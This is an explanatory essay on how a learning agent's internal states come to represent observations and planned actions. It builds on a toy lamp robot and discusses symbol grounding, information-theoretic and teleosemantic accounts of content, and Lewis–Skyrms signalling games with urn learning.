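# How a learning agent's internal states come to signal what it has observed and what it is about to do

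## An agent whose internal states are not yet about anything

A learning agent is a system that senses its surroundings, acts on them and changes how it acts based on the results. Animals are learning agents, and so are robots and computer programs that engineers train by reward. An agent's internal states are conditions inside it that can vary and that come between sensing and acting, such as the firing of a group of neurons, the activity of some units in an artificial neural network, or a single bit of memory. After training, some of these states correlate with things outside the agent or with its actions. For example, one state may occur only when food has appeared on the left, and another only just before the agent moves left. Psychologists, neuroscientists and engineers study how such states come about. Philosophers ask whether this correlation is enough for a state to be about something,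 as a sentence or a map is.

### The lamp robot

The problem is easiest to see in an agent small enough to describe completely, such as a robot in front of a lamp. On each trial, the lamp shines red or green with equal probability, then goes dark. While the lamp shines, the robot sets one bit, the memory bit, to 0 or 1. Later, in the dark, it reads the memory bit and sets a second bit, the plan bit. Then it reads the plan bit and turns left or right. It receives a reward of 1 for turning left after red or right after green, and 0 otherwise.

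The robot needs the memory bit because its sensors give the same reading when it turns, whichever colour the lamp showed. Without memory, it could turn correctly only half the time. The plan bit is not strictly necessary, since the robot could choose its turn directly from the memory bit, but including it gives the example one state that follows an observation and another that precedes an action.

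Suppose that before training the robot sets each bit, and picks each turn, as if by tossing a coin. Neither bit then has any connection with the lamp or the turn, and nothing in the wiring reserves the value 1 for red or for left. Training has to settle how the colour sets the memory bit, how the memory bit sets the plan bit, and how the plan bit sets the turn. Each of these three rules has two possible inputs and two possible outputs, so it comes in four versions, two that ignore the input and two that give a different output for each input. That makes 64 combinations, of which only four earn the reward on every trial. The memory bit is 1 after red in two of those four and 1 after green in the other two. Likewise, the plan bit is 1 before a left turn in two of them and 1 before a right turn in the other two. The bits must therefore differ between the colours, but either value can go with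 either colour.

The robot is an instance of the basic picture of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this picture as a loop. The environment presents a state, the agent selects an action according to its policy (its rule for choosing), the environment returns a reward and moves to a new state, and the cycle repeats. In the simplest version the agent sees everything that matters to its choice. Where it does not, as with a lamp that has gone dark, it may need some internal state to bridge the gap. *Agent policies from higher-order causal functions* (2025) writes such an agent as a pair of functions:

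U: M × A × Ω → M  (old memory, action and observation give new memory)

π: M → A  (memory gives action)

For the lamp robot, M contains the four settings of its two bits. Reward is not part of either function but changes both between trials, so the robot never receives a description of what its bits should stand for.

Engineers have built machines much like this one. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling gave a simulated cart a bit that it could set or clear as one of its actions and then read as part of its next input. The cart had to shuttle between a loading place and an unloading place, but it could not sense whether it was carrying a load. One bit is enough to solve the task. The cart sets the bit at the unloading place, drives right while it stays set, clears it at the loading place, and drives left. In a version with five locations, most training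 runs settled on the shortest possible trip, which takes nine steps.

### How much a bit carries

Mutual information measures how closely the memory bit follows the lamp. It is the reduction in uncertainty about one variable that comes from learning the value of another. With L for the lamp's colour and M for the memory bit,

I(L; M) = H(L) − H(L | M).

H(L), the entropy of L, is the uncertainty about the lamp's colour before anyone looks at the memory bit. It is 1 bit when the two colours are equally likely. H(L | M) is the average uncertainty that remains after looking. If the memory bit always matches the lamp under some fixed code, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 1 bit. If it matches on 90% of trials, with errors equally common for both colours, the remaining uncertainty is −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1), or about 0.47 bits, and the mutual information is about 1 −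 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

One error in ten causes a loss of more than a tenth because the recipient does not know which symbols are wrong, as Shannon (1948) explained in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. If a line is so noisy that its output is unrelated to its input, half of its binary symbols are still right by chance, but it transmits no information. In Shannon's example, a line that carries 1,000 binary symbols a second and garbles 1% of them transmits 919 bits a second, whereas subtracting the errors would give 990.

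Mutual information does not depend on the choice of code, so a bit that is 1 after every green lamp scores the same as a bit that is 1 after every red one. It also does not depend on the order of events, since I(L; M) equals I(M; L). Once the lamp robot has learned its task perfectly, the lamp, the memory bit, the plan bit and the turn each share exactly 1 bit with each of the others. You cannot tell from these numbers alone which internal bit records the lamp and which prepares the turn. In his introduction to Shannon's theory, Weaver similarly warns against confusing information with meaning, since a meaningful message and a nonsensical one can carry equal amounts of information.

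Measurements on trained agents show the expected pattern. In *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a T-maze, a standard memory task in which a cue appears once, at the start of a corridor, and determines which way the agent must turn at the far end. Unlike the lamp robot, which learns from reward, these agents learned by imitating a scripted expert, and their only memory was an internal code with sixteen possible values. When the cue was one of two equally likely kinds, the code in every run that learned the task carried at least 1 bit along the whole corridor (exactly 1 in most runs, up to 1.5 in a few) and 0 after the turn, when the cue no longer mattered. With plain training, all eight runs succeeded in a corridor of five cells, but only three of eight did at 40 cells and five of eight at 80.

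### The symbol grounding problem

Even if the robot's memory bit follows the lamp without error, the bit may not mean anything. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the best-known statement of this problem in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He criticized the theory that thinking consists of manipulating symbols by rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes. People can interpret the symbols in such a system as standing for horses or numbers, but Harnad objected that this interpretation is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", and he asked how it could belong to the system itself.

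Harnad illustrated the problem with a Chinese dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a second language from this dictionary alone would look up one unknown string of characters and find only more unknown strings. The task is very hard but perhaps not hopeless, because codebreakers have managed something like it by drawing on their first language and their experience of the world. A learner with no first language, however, could go from entry to entry forever without finding out what any word stands for. Harnad thought that a purely symbolic model of the mind is in the same position.

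Harnad took the underlying argument from the philosopher John Searle. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English for matching one set of characters to another. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so running a program cannot by itself be enough for understanding.

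Searle's critics suggested that a computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs would perceive and act, unlike the man in the room. This objection bears directly on the lamp robot. Searle replied by imagining the man inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out drive the motors, but he does not know this and follows his rules as before. In the lamp robot, he would receive one of two squiggles, flip a switch, later check that switch and flip another, and never learn that there was a lamp. Searle concluded that such a robot has no intentional states, meaning states that are about something, and moves only as a result of its wiring and program.

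The man's ignorance shows that nobody inside the robot understands what the switches stand for. It is less clear whether it also shows that the switches stand for nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, treat these as separate questions. They read Searle as concerned with understanding, and Harnad as asking how a symbol inside a system can be meaningful whether or not the system understands anything. If the questions are separate, a memory bit in a robot that understands nothing could still be about the lamp, and the Chinese room would not rule this out. Searle would have disagreed, since he held that symbols in a computer symbolize something only to the people who program and use it.

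Harnad reserved the word "symbol" for tokens that combine, by explicit rules, into larger expressions that can be interpreted systematically. Two bits in a robot fall well short of that definition, but the problem does not depend on it. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the same problem arises for neural networks, which compute with vectors (lists of numbers). A number or a bit has no more connection with the world in itself than a Chinese character has.

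Harnad's own solution builds meaning up from the senses. An iconic representation is an analog copy of the pattern that an object casts on the sense organs, and an agent can compare two such copies to judge how alike two horses look. A categorical representation keeps only the features that reliably distinguish horses from things the agent might confuse with them. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn these features from examples with feedback. The agent can then attach an arbitrary name to the category and combine names into descriptions. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes could identify a zebra on first seeing one, after learning that a zebra is a horse with stripes. In the lamp robot, the light sensor's raw reading would be the iconic representation. A filter that kept only the difference between red and green would supply the categorical one, and the memory bit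 would serve as the name.

Harnad argued that an agent that reliably produces "horse" in front of horses has not said "this is a horse", because nothing in its behaviour corresponds to "this" or "is". He considered a stock of such names only "an inert taxonomy" until the agent can combine them into propositions. By that standard, a perfectly trained memory bit does not state that the lamp was red, even though it is reliably connected with red lamps.

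Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that linking a name to a sensory representation only links one representation to another, and does not explain how the sensory one comes to be about the world. Harnad holds that this last link is purely causal and needs no interpretation. Yet a photograph also has a causal link to its subject, and Harnad denies that the image in a camera means anything except to a viewer. The ability to combine names therefore has to supply whatever the causal links lack, and he does not explain why it should. His scheme also does little to explain the plan bit, which comes before a movement and has no sensory pattern of its own to copy or filter. Philosophers have since proposed other solutions, and the dispute now extends to language models. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that some of these models can solve the problem, whereas *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language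 Models* (2025) argues that they circumvent it by working on text to which people have already given meaning.

### Three questions, and why labels answer none of them

The lamp robot helps separate three questions that discussions of grounding tend to treat as one. The first is how training turns random bits into bits that reliably follow the lamp and precede the turn. The second is whether that association amounts to meaning, which would remain open even if an engineer had an equation for every change in the robot's settings. If the memory bit is about the lamp, then taking its "red" value after a green light is a mistake, not just statistically unusual. The third is what kind of meaning the bit has, if it has any. The value that follows red might be a statement (the lamp was red) or an order (turn left). A bit that made the robot go back and check the lamp might even count as a question.

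Searle challenged anyone who credits a thermostat with beliefs, writing that real beliefs have a direction of fit. A belief, like a statement, needs correcting when it doesn't match the world, whereas an order calls for the world to change to match it. The figure of 1 bit doesn't show whether a mismatch between the memory bit and the world would call for changing the bit or changing the world.

A label such as "1 = red" beside the memory bit in the robot's documentation may accurately report a correlation that anyone can check. But the correlation existed before the label and would survive its removal, so the label cannot explain how it arose. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott proposed a test for mistaking a name for an explanation, which Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You* recounts: replace the suggestive names in a program with arbitrary ones, so that STATE-OF-MIND becomes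 G1073, and see whether the program still looks impressive. The lamp robot passes in one respect, since it turns correctly whatever its bits are called, but renaming them removes the appearance that someone has explained why the memory bit is about a colour.

Labeling a bit doesn't show that it has a meaning of its own either. A reader can attach a label to anything, including the untrained robot's bits, and Searle remarked that nothing prevents people from treating what goes in and out of his stomach as information. The reader also relies on their own understanding of red to interpret the label "red". Kennington (2026) reports in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* that his university students are regularly stumped when asked what "red" means, although they all know. Writing the word next to a bit does not give the robot that knowledge.

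Researchers have described much the same signal both as a statement and as an order. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) describes the cue in its T-maze as informing the agent which of two hallways it is in, one with the reward up at the junction and one with the reward down. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a chain of T-mazes in which the cue (1,0) stands for "turn left" and (0,1) for "turn right". In both tasks, the agent receives a pair of binary numbers at the start of a corridor and has to turn accordingly at the end, but it never receives the English description. The names "memory bit" and "plan bit" are descriptions of the same sort, and they indicate only when in the trial the robot sets each bit.

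## When carrying information falls short of meaning

The simplest proposal for grounding an internal state is that correlation is enough, as long as it holds across the right range of situations. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposes this in *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*. By his definition, a variable X inside an agent is a symbol for a variable x outside it, in a set of environments E, if and only if someone who knows X can predict x well throughout E. High mutual information between X and x would be evidence of this, as would low uncertainty about x once X is known, written H(x | X).

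By this criterion, the memory bit is a symbol for the lamp's colour in the trained lamp robot but not in the untrained one. Anyone can check this by running trials, without deciding whether the robot understands anything. Armstrong thinks much of the work on grounding has been about how symbols could be grounded in theory, when it should have been about whether a particular symbol is well grounded for a particular concept.

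### Why the set of environments matters

Armstrong includes the set of environments, E, because people arguing about understanding tend to pick different cases. One side describes a case in which the internal variable follows what it supposedly stands for, and the other finds a case in which it doesn't and concludes that the agent never really understood. Armstrong reads Searle's remarks about the thermostat this way. If someone leaves the thermostat's thermometer in the sun, its internal variable stops following the room's temperature. Two people who disagree about the thermostat may have different sets of environments in mind.

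*Syntax vs semantics: alarm better example than thermostat* gives a clearer example, in which a greenhouse is supposed to be empty and x is whether a person is inside. A door alarm goes off when the door opens and breaks a circuit. It misses a burglar who climbs through a window, and the wind can set it off. A heat-detecting camera does better, but an intruder can spray its lens with infrared-blocking paint, and a bear might trigger it. An attentive guard is hard to fool into either missing a person or raising a false alarm. A resourceful person who spends all their time and money on watching the greenhouse is harder to fool, and a superintelligent robot with the same job is harder still.

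Each of these watchers tracks x in a much larger set of environments than the one before, but the larger set does not always contain the smaller one. For example, someone who paints over the camera and then walks in through the door escapes the camera but sets off the alarm. Armstrong adds that no computable agent can be right in every possible environment, so no symbol is perfectly grounded by his standard.

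He also points out that the door alarm's variable follows the state of the circuit much more closely than it follows the presence of a person, so if it stands for anything, it stands for the circuit. The lamp robot has a similar problem. If someone shines a red torch at the sensor while the lamp is green, the memory bit may take its red value, which matches the sensor's reading but not the lamp's colour. In any set of environments that includes the torch, the bit is therefore a better symbol for the sensor's reading than for the lamp's colour, even though a memory of a red lamp is supposed to be about the lamp.

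A narrow set of environments has the opposite problem, because too many features occur together. Armstrong imagines a neural network trained on pictures of black cats and white dogs. Its output tracks "cat" and "black" equally well, and he accepts that there is no answer to which one it stands for until the network sees a white cat or a black dog. In the lamp robot's training, "the lamp was red" and "a left turn will be rewarded" are true on exactly the same trials, so the memory bit is equally a symbol for both.

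### Information that nobody uses

A slice of toast lying by the road raises the probability that someone carrying breakfast went past, though few people would say that the toast means this. Armstrong's criterion does not cover the toast because it is not inside an agent, but agents contain plenty of similar traces. The light that reaches the robot's sensor also falls on its casing, and red and green light may warm the paint by slightly different amounts. Someone with a sensitive enough instrument could then work out the lamp's colour from the casing for a while after the lamp went dark. The casing could carry as much information about the lamp as the memory bit does without affecting which way the robot turns.

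Godfrey-Smith (2012) points out in *Sender-Receiver Systems Within and Between Organisms* that mutual information is found throughout physical systems. A reader can use some of it even though nothing produced it for that purpose. Biologists call such a sign a cue, as when clouds are a cue to the weather. A very clever reader can infer a great deal from accidental traces, but a simple mechanism can use only simple ones. The warm casing is not even a cue for the lamp robot, since no part of the robot reads it.

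One could therefore add to Armstrong's criterion that the agent must use the state. That excludes the casing, but it still allows systems that use the state badly. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) describes a sender that gives a distinct signal for each situation and a receiver that always responds with the worst available action. The signals carry exactly as much information as they would if the receiver always chose the best action. Similarly, a lamp robot that turned right after every red lamp and left after every green one would have a full bit of information in its memory and would never earn a reward. Either its memory bit is written in the wrong code or its plan bit depends on the wrong reading of that code, and the amount of information does not determine which.

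### Fitting a waterfall to the lamp

So far the outside variable has been something ordinary, like a lamp or an intruder. But if we can define the variable however we like, we can find one that correlates perfectly with any internal state. Armstrong raised this difficulty himself. We could list every state that a chaotic process near the greenhouse, such as a waterfall, passes through while the guard believes there is an intruder, and every state it passes through while the guard believes there isn't, then define a variable that is 1 for states on the first list and 0 for states on the second. The guard's belief correlates perfectly with this variable, even though the variable has nothing to do with intruders.

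Philosophers have used the same freedom to argue against the view that the mind is a computer. Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton (a simple abstract machine with a limited number of states) if its physical states are matched to the machine's states in a suitable way. Searle suggested that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. If these arguments work, a system computes something only relative to an observer who chooses how to match the states. Whether a bit stands for a red lamp might then depend on an observer too.

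Suppose someone watches the lamp robot for n trials and records the lamp's colour and the state of a nearby waterfall on each one. No two states of the waterfall are exactly alike, so these records form a look-up table that gives the right colour for all n trials. Judged on those trials alone, the waterfall is as good a record of the lamp as the robot's trained memory bit. On trial n + 1, however, the waterfall enters a state that is not in the table. The lamp's next colour is independent of the waterfall, so any rule for extending the table will be right half the time.

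The trained bit's table needs only one entry, which records whether 1 goes with red or with green. An observer who fills this in after the first trial can use the bit to predict the colour on all the others. The waterfall's table needs n entries, one for each trial, and together they are just a copy of the lamp's history. An untrained bit, set by coin tosses, might also match the lamp on every trial under one of the two fixed codes, but the chance is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, or about 1 in 524,000 for 20 trials.

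Armstrong's criterion can exclude the look-up table if E includes trials that nobody has run yet and the code stays fixed. Researchers who train probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity, test them on new data for much the same reason. Armstrong also requires the outside variable to make sense without reference to the internal one, and he counts a complicated definition against it. David Chalmers gave a similar answer to Putnam and Searle. A system that really implements a chess program would also respond correctly to moves its opponent did not make, and a wall would not.

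A sceptic can reply that someone still has to decide which definitions are simple, and that "red" seems simple to people because of how their eyes work. The lamp robot's use of its memory bit doesn't depend on that decision, because the wiring that sets the plan bit applies the same fixed code to the memory bit on every trial. Nothing in the waterfall applies a fixed code to its states. This difference is a reason to look for meaning in how the agent uses a state, and not only in what an observer could infer from it.

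### How a state could be wrong

A belief can be false and a map can be inaccurate, but it is hard to see how a state could be either if it simply means whatever it correlates with. If the robot's light sensor is noisy, so that the memory bit is 1 after 90% of red lamps and 10% of green ones, what does a 1 mean?

The philosopher Brian Skyrms answered such questions with information theory. As Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, explains, Skyrms took the content of a signal to be the list of all the changes it makes to the probabilities of states of the world. Shea and colleagues use a simpler version, in which the content is the list of probabilities given the signal. For the noisy bit this is

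⟨P(red | M = 1), P(green | M = 1)⟩ = ⟨0.9, 0.1⟩.

A list like this translates into a statement only if it contains a zero, because otherwise the signal rules nothing out. A noiseless bit has the list ⟨1, 0⟩, which translates into "the lamp was red". This statement is never false, because the zero means that a 1 never follows a green lamp. In the noisy bit, a 1 sometimes does follow a green lamp, so its list contains no zero and doesn't translate into a statement, which means that neither bit can be mistaken. Reading a 1 as "the lamp was red, or it was green and the sensor was noisy" does not help, since that is also true every time.

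On Skyrms's account, a signal carries misinformation when it raises the probability of a state that is not the actual one. A 1 after a green lamp qualifies, because it raises the probability of red from 0.5 to 0.9. Shea and colleagues object that merely vague signals qualify too. Suppose there are three equally likely states and a signal occurs only in the first two. The signal raises the probability of each of those two from 1/3 to 1/2, so it always carries misinformation about one of them, even though "it is the first or the second" is true whenever the signal occurs.

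Another option is to measure how far the signal is from the truth. Godfrey-Smith suggests −log₂ P(actual state | signal), which is 0 when the signal makes the actual state certain. In the noisy robot, when the actual state is 1, the distance is 0.15 bits after a red lamp and 3.32 bits after a green one. This is a reasonable measure of accuracy on a single trial, but it comes in degrees and has no threshold at which a signal becomes false.

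Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, agrees that Skyrms's account has trouble with misrepresentation. He proposes that a signal's content depends on the information it would carry at the nearest separating equilibrium, a stable arrangement in which each state of the world has its own signal. For the noisy robot, the nearest such arrangement pairs 1 with red, so a 1 after a green lamp is false. An untrained bit is equally close to both codes, so it gets no content, which seems right. The proposal accounts for misrepresentation by comparing the signal with a standard it fails to meet. Correlation alone does not supply that standard, and most other accounts take one from the idea of a function.

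### Dretske, Millikan and Shea

A heart's function is to pump blood, even when it fails to do so. If an internal state likewise had the function of indicating something, it could fail to indicate it, and that failure would be a mistake.

Fred Dretske thought that learning could provide such functions. While an animal is learning, one of its internal states may indicate some condition in the world. If learning connects that state to a movement because the state indicates the condition, the state acquires the function of indicating it. If the state later occurs without the condition, it misrepresents the world. In the lamp robot, a 1 happened to go with red during training, and rewards strengthened the connection from 1 to a left turn because 1 went with red. A 1 after a green lamp is therefore an error, even if such errors become frequent.

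The account depends on what the state indicated during training. In his early work, Dretske held that a signal indicates a condition only if it raises the probability of that condition to one. A bit that was noisy throughout training never met this strict standard, so learning had no indicator to recruit. If raising the probability somewhat is enough, the bit indicated many things, including the sensor's reading. Jerry Fodor raised a counterfactual objection to an earlier version of Dretske's account. If someone had shone a red torch during training, it would have set the bit to 1. Arguably, then, the bit indicated "red lamp or red torch" all along, and its response to a torch after training is not a mistake.

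Ruth Millikan started from the part of the system that uses the state, which she called its consumer. On her view, content is the condition under which the consumer's response succeeded in those past cases that explain why the arrangement survived. Shea and colleagues illustrate this with vervet monkeys, which run for the trees on hearing a particular call. Running has been useful when there was a snake, so the call means "snake", even if snakes are rare and many of the calls are false alarms. In the lamp robot, a 1 leads to a left turn, and left turns paid when the lamp had been red. It does not matter how noisy the sensor was, provided that the arrangement did well enough to survive. (Millikan holds that signals this simple direct the consumer as well as describing the world.)

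One objection is that success depends on more than the lamp. A left turn succeeded only if the battery had charge and the wheels gripped the floor, but the memory bit surely isn't about the floor. The natural reply is that grip helps right turns as much as left turns, whereas the lamp's colour explains why turning left works when the bit is 1 and turning right works when it is 0. That seems correct, though it makes the account rely again on correlation between the bit and the world.

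It can also be difficult to say what the consumer is. The lamp robot has an obvious one, because one part of its wiring sets the memory bit and another part reads it, but brains are less clearly divided. Nicholas Shea worried that if content requires a consumer, neurons might turn out to have no content, which would also rule out most of the representations that cognitive scientists describe. *How Reductive Analyses Are Confused and How to Fix Them* (Salay, 2021) describes this worry and the alternative that Shea published in 2018.

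Shea's alternative starts with what the whole system achieves. Some systems keep pursuing an outcome despite obstacles, as a rat does when it reaches food in a maze by a short route, a long one or a detour. Shea calls this a robust outcome, and producing it is one of the system's task functions. An internal state has content when the system uses a correlation between that state and the world to perform such a function. The correlation that directly explains the performance determines the content. On Salay's reading, a thermostat does not meet these conditions, because it cannot work around a broken part and a description of its mechanism already explains everything it does.

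The lamp robot is a borderline case on Shea's account. It earns its reward after either colour by exploiting a correlation between its memory bit and the lamp, but if something blocked the left turn, it could not find another route. The account applies more clearly to the rat, or to a robot that could take several routes to the reward.

Salay accepts that the account is a rigorous method for describing internal states as representations, but she objects to the further claim that the states really have content. Shea compares explanations that mention content with explanations that trace each small cause in turn, and finds that the second kind leaves out the connection with the goal. Salay replies that the second kind is too weak a rival, because dynamical systems theory, which describes how a system and its surroundings change together, can also explain goal-directed behaviour without mentioning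 content. Even if talk of content is the best way to explain the rat's behaviour, someone could treat it as only a useful description that people apply to the rat's neurons. Salay's argument shows that the usefulness of the description is not enough to establish that the neurons have content, although it does not show that they lack it.

### Fly or speck

In simple systems, a state usually has the same content whether we define content by the information the state carries or by the conditions under which the action it prompts succeeds. The standard example of a conflict is a frog that snaps at small dark things moving past it. Its eyes cannot distinguish nutritious flies from harmless specks, so the same internal state occurs for both. Planer and Godfrey-Smith, in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, note that the state's informational content is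 "fly or speck", while the success condition of the action it prompts is just "fly".

To illustrate the conflict with invented numbers, suppose that a fly is present 10% of the time, a speck 30% and nothing 60%. If the frog snaps, it gains 5 units when there is a fly and loses 1 otherwise. If it stays still, it gains nothing. Given M, the probabilities of fly, speck and nothing are ⟨0.25, 0.75, 0⟩. Snapping when M occurs therefore gains the frog 0.25 × 5 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.5 units on average, so selection would favour it, although three in four of these snaps catch only a speck.

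Shea and colleagues define a second list, the functional content, to capture which states keep the arrangement going. It exists only if some process of selection maintains the arrangement at an equilibrium. The baseline is the average payoff from the best policy that ignores signals. Where the sender and receiver have the same payoffs, each state gets the weight

P(state | M) × (payoff in that state − baseline),

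and states that pay no more than the baseline get zero. Scaling the weights to add up to 1 gives the content. The frog's baseline is 0, since always snapping would lose 0.4 units on average. Only flies pay more than that, so the functional content of M is ⟨1, 0, 0⟩, or "fly". M is therefore false on three occasions out of four. M raises the probability of a speck by 45 percentage points and of a fly by only 15, but the link with flies is the one that explains why frogs still snap.

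The definition also works for the noisy lamp robot, if training cannot remove the noise. Always turning the same way earns 0.5 on average. Turning left after a 1 earns more than that if the lamp was red and nothing if it was green. The informational content of a 1 is ⟨0.9, 0.1⟩, which does not amount to a statement, but its functional content is ⟨1, 0⟩, "the lamp was red", which is false one time in ten.

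The result can be sensitive to details that seem irrelevant, however. One of Shea and colleagues' own cases has three equally likely states but only two signals, with these payoffs for both parties:

| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| State 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| State 3 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The first signal occurs in states 1 and 2 and leads to act 1. The second occurs in state 3 and leads to act 3. Without signals, the best policy is to always choose act 3, which earns 4 on average. Act 1 earns exactly 4 in state 2, no more than the baseline, so the first signal means "state 1" and is false half the time. If act 3 earned 9 in state 3 instead of 10, the baseline would fall to about 3.67, state 2 would get a small weight, and the first signal would mean "state 1 or state 2", which is always true. So a slight change in what act 3 earns in state 3, where the first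 signal never occurs, would turn that signal from often false to never false. This is a reason to treat the definition as a first attempt, which is how Shea and colleagues present it.

Planer and Godfrey-Smith think it is a mistake to ask whether the frog's state really means "fly" or "fly or speck". The state is connected to the world by how it arises, what it leads to and why the frog has it, and different connections matter in different contexts. In simple cases they all give the same answer about what a state means, which encourages people to think that each sign has one meaning. Elsewhere, Godfrey-Smith suggests that the word "content" is misleading because it makes meaning sound like something that is either in a sign or not.

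A drawback of this reply is that whether the frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a speck depends on which connection the question is about. The snap is a mistake relative to the success condition but not relative to the information. Both answers still rest on facts about frogs, flies and specks that would hold even if no one were interpreting the frog. A pluralist can therefore give up on a single correct meaning without conceding that meaning exists only in an observer's interpretation.

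### A robot without a history

Dretske and Millikan both make content depend on the past. The standard objection to such views is a case Donald Davidson described in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp near Davidson, destroying his body and, by coincidence, turning the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and appears to write philosophy. Swampman has no history of learning or evolution, so on these accounts none of his internal states are about anything. Many people find that hard to believe, because he can apparently discuss the weather. Davidson concluded that Swampman could not mean what Davidson meant by "house", because Swampman had never learned the word.

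The lamp robot has a less exotic version of the problem. If an engineer picked its three rules at random and switched learning off, about one robot in sixteen would behave perfectly without training, because four of the 64 combinations earn the reward every time. No test of behaviour or wiring could distinguish such a robot from a trained one with the same rules. The memory bits of both are symbols for the lamp by Armstrong's criterion, but only the trained robot's bit is about anything by Dretske's and Millikan's.

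Millikan accepted this kind of conclusion. If an exact copy of a heart formed by accident, it would have no function in her sense, since nothing selected it for pumping. How much this matters depends on what content is supposed to explain. Each robot's next turn depends only on its present wiring, so if content is meant to explain that turn, it is odd that only one robot has content. But the lucky robot got its rules by chance, while the trained robot's history explains why it has these rules and not one of the other 60 combinations. Rewards kept the connection from 1 to a left turn because 1 went with red lamps.

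The difference may also be short-lived. If the engineer switches learning on, rewards will begin to keep the lucky robot's rules in place, since changes that make it turn the wrong way will tend not to last. Its bits would then meet Shea and colleagues' condition that a process of selection maintain the arrangement. Without learning, they would never meet it, however many times the robot turned the right way.

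## How reinforcement turns an arbitrary state into a signal

Unlike the lucky robot, which got a working code by chance, a robot that has to learn one faces a circular problem. Setting the memory bit to 1 after a red lamp helps only if a 1 leads to a left turn, and turning left after a 1 helps only if a 1 tends to follow red lamps. While either half of the code is random, the robot earns no more reward than chance, whatever it does with the other half.

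### From rational players to selection

The philosopher David Lewis described this problem in 1969 as a game for two players. The sender observes the state of the world and chooses a signal, and the receiver observes only the signal and chooses an act. Both get a payoff if the act suits the state. Nothing ties any signal to any state in advance. In an example discussed in The Philosophers' Magazine, a sexton hangs one lantern or two to warn colonists whether an invasion is coming by land or by sea. One lantern for land and two for sea would work perfectly, and so would the reverse.

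Lewis called each of these perfect codes a signalling system. Once both players follow one, neither gains by departing from it alone, so the convention can be stable even though it is arbitrary. Zubek, Korbak and Raczaszek-Leonardi (2023) point out in *Models of symbol emergence in communication* that Lewis's players were rational agents maximising their reward. Their rationality helps explain why people keep to a convention they already have. It explains less about the lamp robot, because the process that sets the robot's memory bit cannot reason about the process that reads it.

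Brian Skyrms replaced the reasoning with selection. Suppose that senders and receivers inherit fixed strategies and reproduce according to their payoffs. In a standard model called the replicator dynamics, the share xᵢ of a strategy changes at the rate

xᵢ × (payoff of strategy i − average payoff),

so strategies that earn more than the average spread. With two equally likely states, the average payoff rises along every path that the populations can take, which rules out endless cycles. Skyrms, in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, reports that almost every starting mix ends in a signalling system, even when it includes senders who ignore the state and receivers who ignore the signal. No individual has to know that there is a code.

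### The urn rule

Selection needs populations, but the lamp robot has only one writer (the process that sets the memory bit) and one reader (the process that acts on it). Learning can produce signals without populations. In *Learning to signal*, Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues analyse a very simple learning rule, which they describe using urns full of balls. We can fit the robot to Lewis's game by leaving out the plan bit for now and having the memory bit directly control how the robot turns.

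The writer has one urn for red and one for green, and each starts with one ball marked 1 and one marked 0. The reader has one urn for each value of the bit, and each starts with one ball marked "left" and one marked "right".

1. The lamp shines. The writer draws a ball at random from the urn for that colour and sets the bit to the number on the ball.
2. The lamp goes dark. The reader draws a ball from the urn for the bit's value and turns the way the ball says.
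3. If the turn earns a reward, the writer and the reader each return their ball and add another like it. Otherwise they just return the balls.

On the first trial, every draw is a coin toss and the chance of a reward is 0.5. Suppose that the lamp is red, the bit takes the value 1, the robot turns left and the reward comes. The red urn now has two balls marked 1 and one marked 0, and the reader's urn for 1 has two balls marked "left" and one marked "right". The other two urns have not changed. On the next trial there are four ways to succeed:

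| Lamp | Bit | Turn | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | Left | 1/2 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 16/72 |
| Green | 0 | Right | 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 9/72 |
| Red | 0 | Left | 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 6/72 |
| Green | 1 | Right | 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 6/72 |

The total is 37/72, or about 0.514, which is hardly better than before, but the balance between the two codes has shifted much more. The first two rows belong to the code in which 1 goes with red, and the last two belong to the second code. Each code started at 18/72, but the first now has 25/72 and the second has 12/72. The next reward is therefore about twice as likely to strengthen the first code as the second.

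The same thing happens at any stage of training. Let a and b be the numbers of balls marked 1 and 0 in the red urn, and c and d the numbers marked 1 and 0 in the green urn. The reader's urns contain the same four numbers, because each reward adds one ball on each side. The chance of success works out as

1/2 + (ad − bc)² / [2(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)].

With a = 2 and the others at 1, this gives 1/2 + 1/72 = 37/72. When ad = bc, neither code has an advantage and the robot does no better than chance. Argiento and colleagues prove that this balance is unstable. The first reward always upsets it, and whenever ad and bc differ, the next trial is expected to widen the gap between them. The gap is measured in shares of the total, so the growing number of balls doesn't matter.

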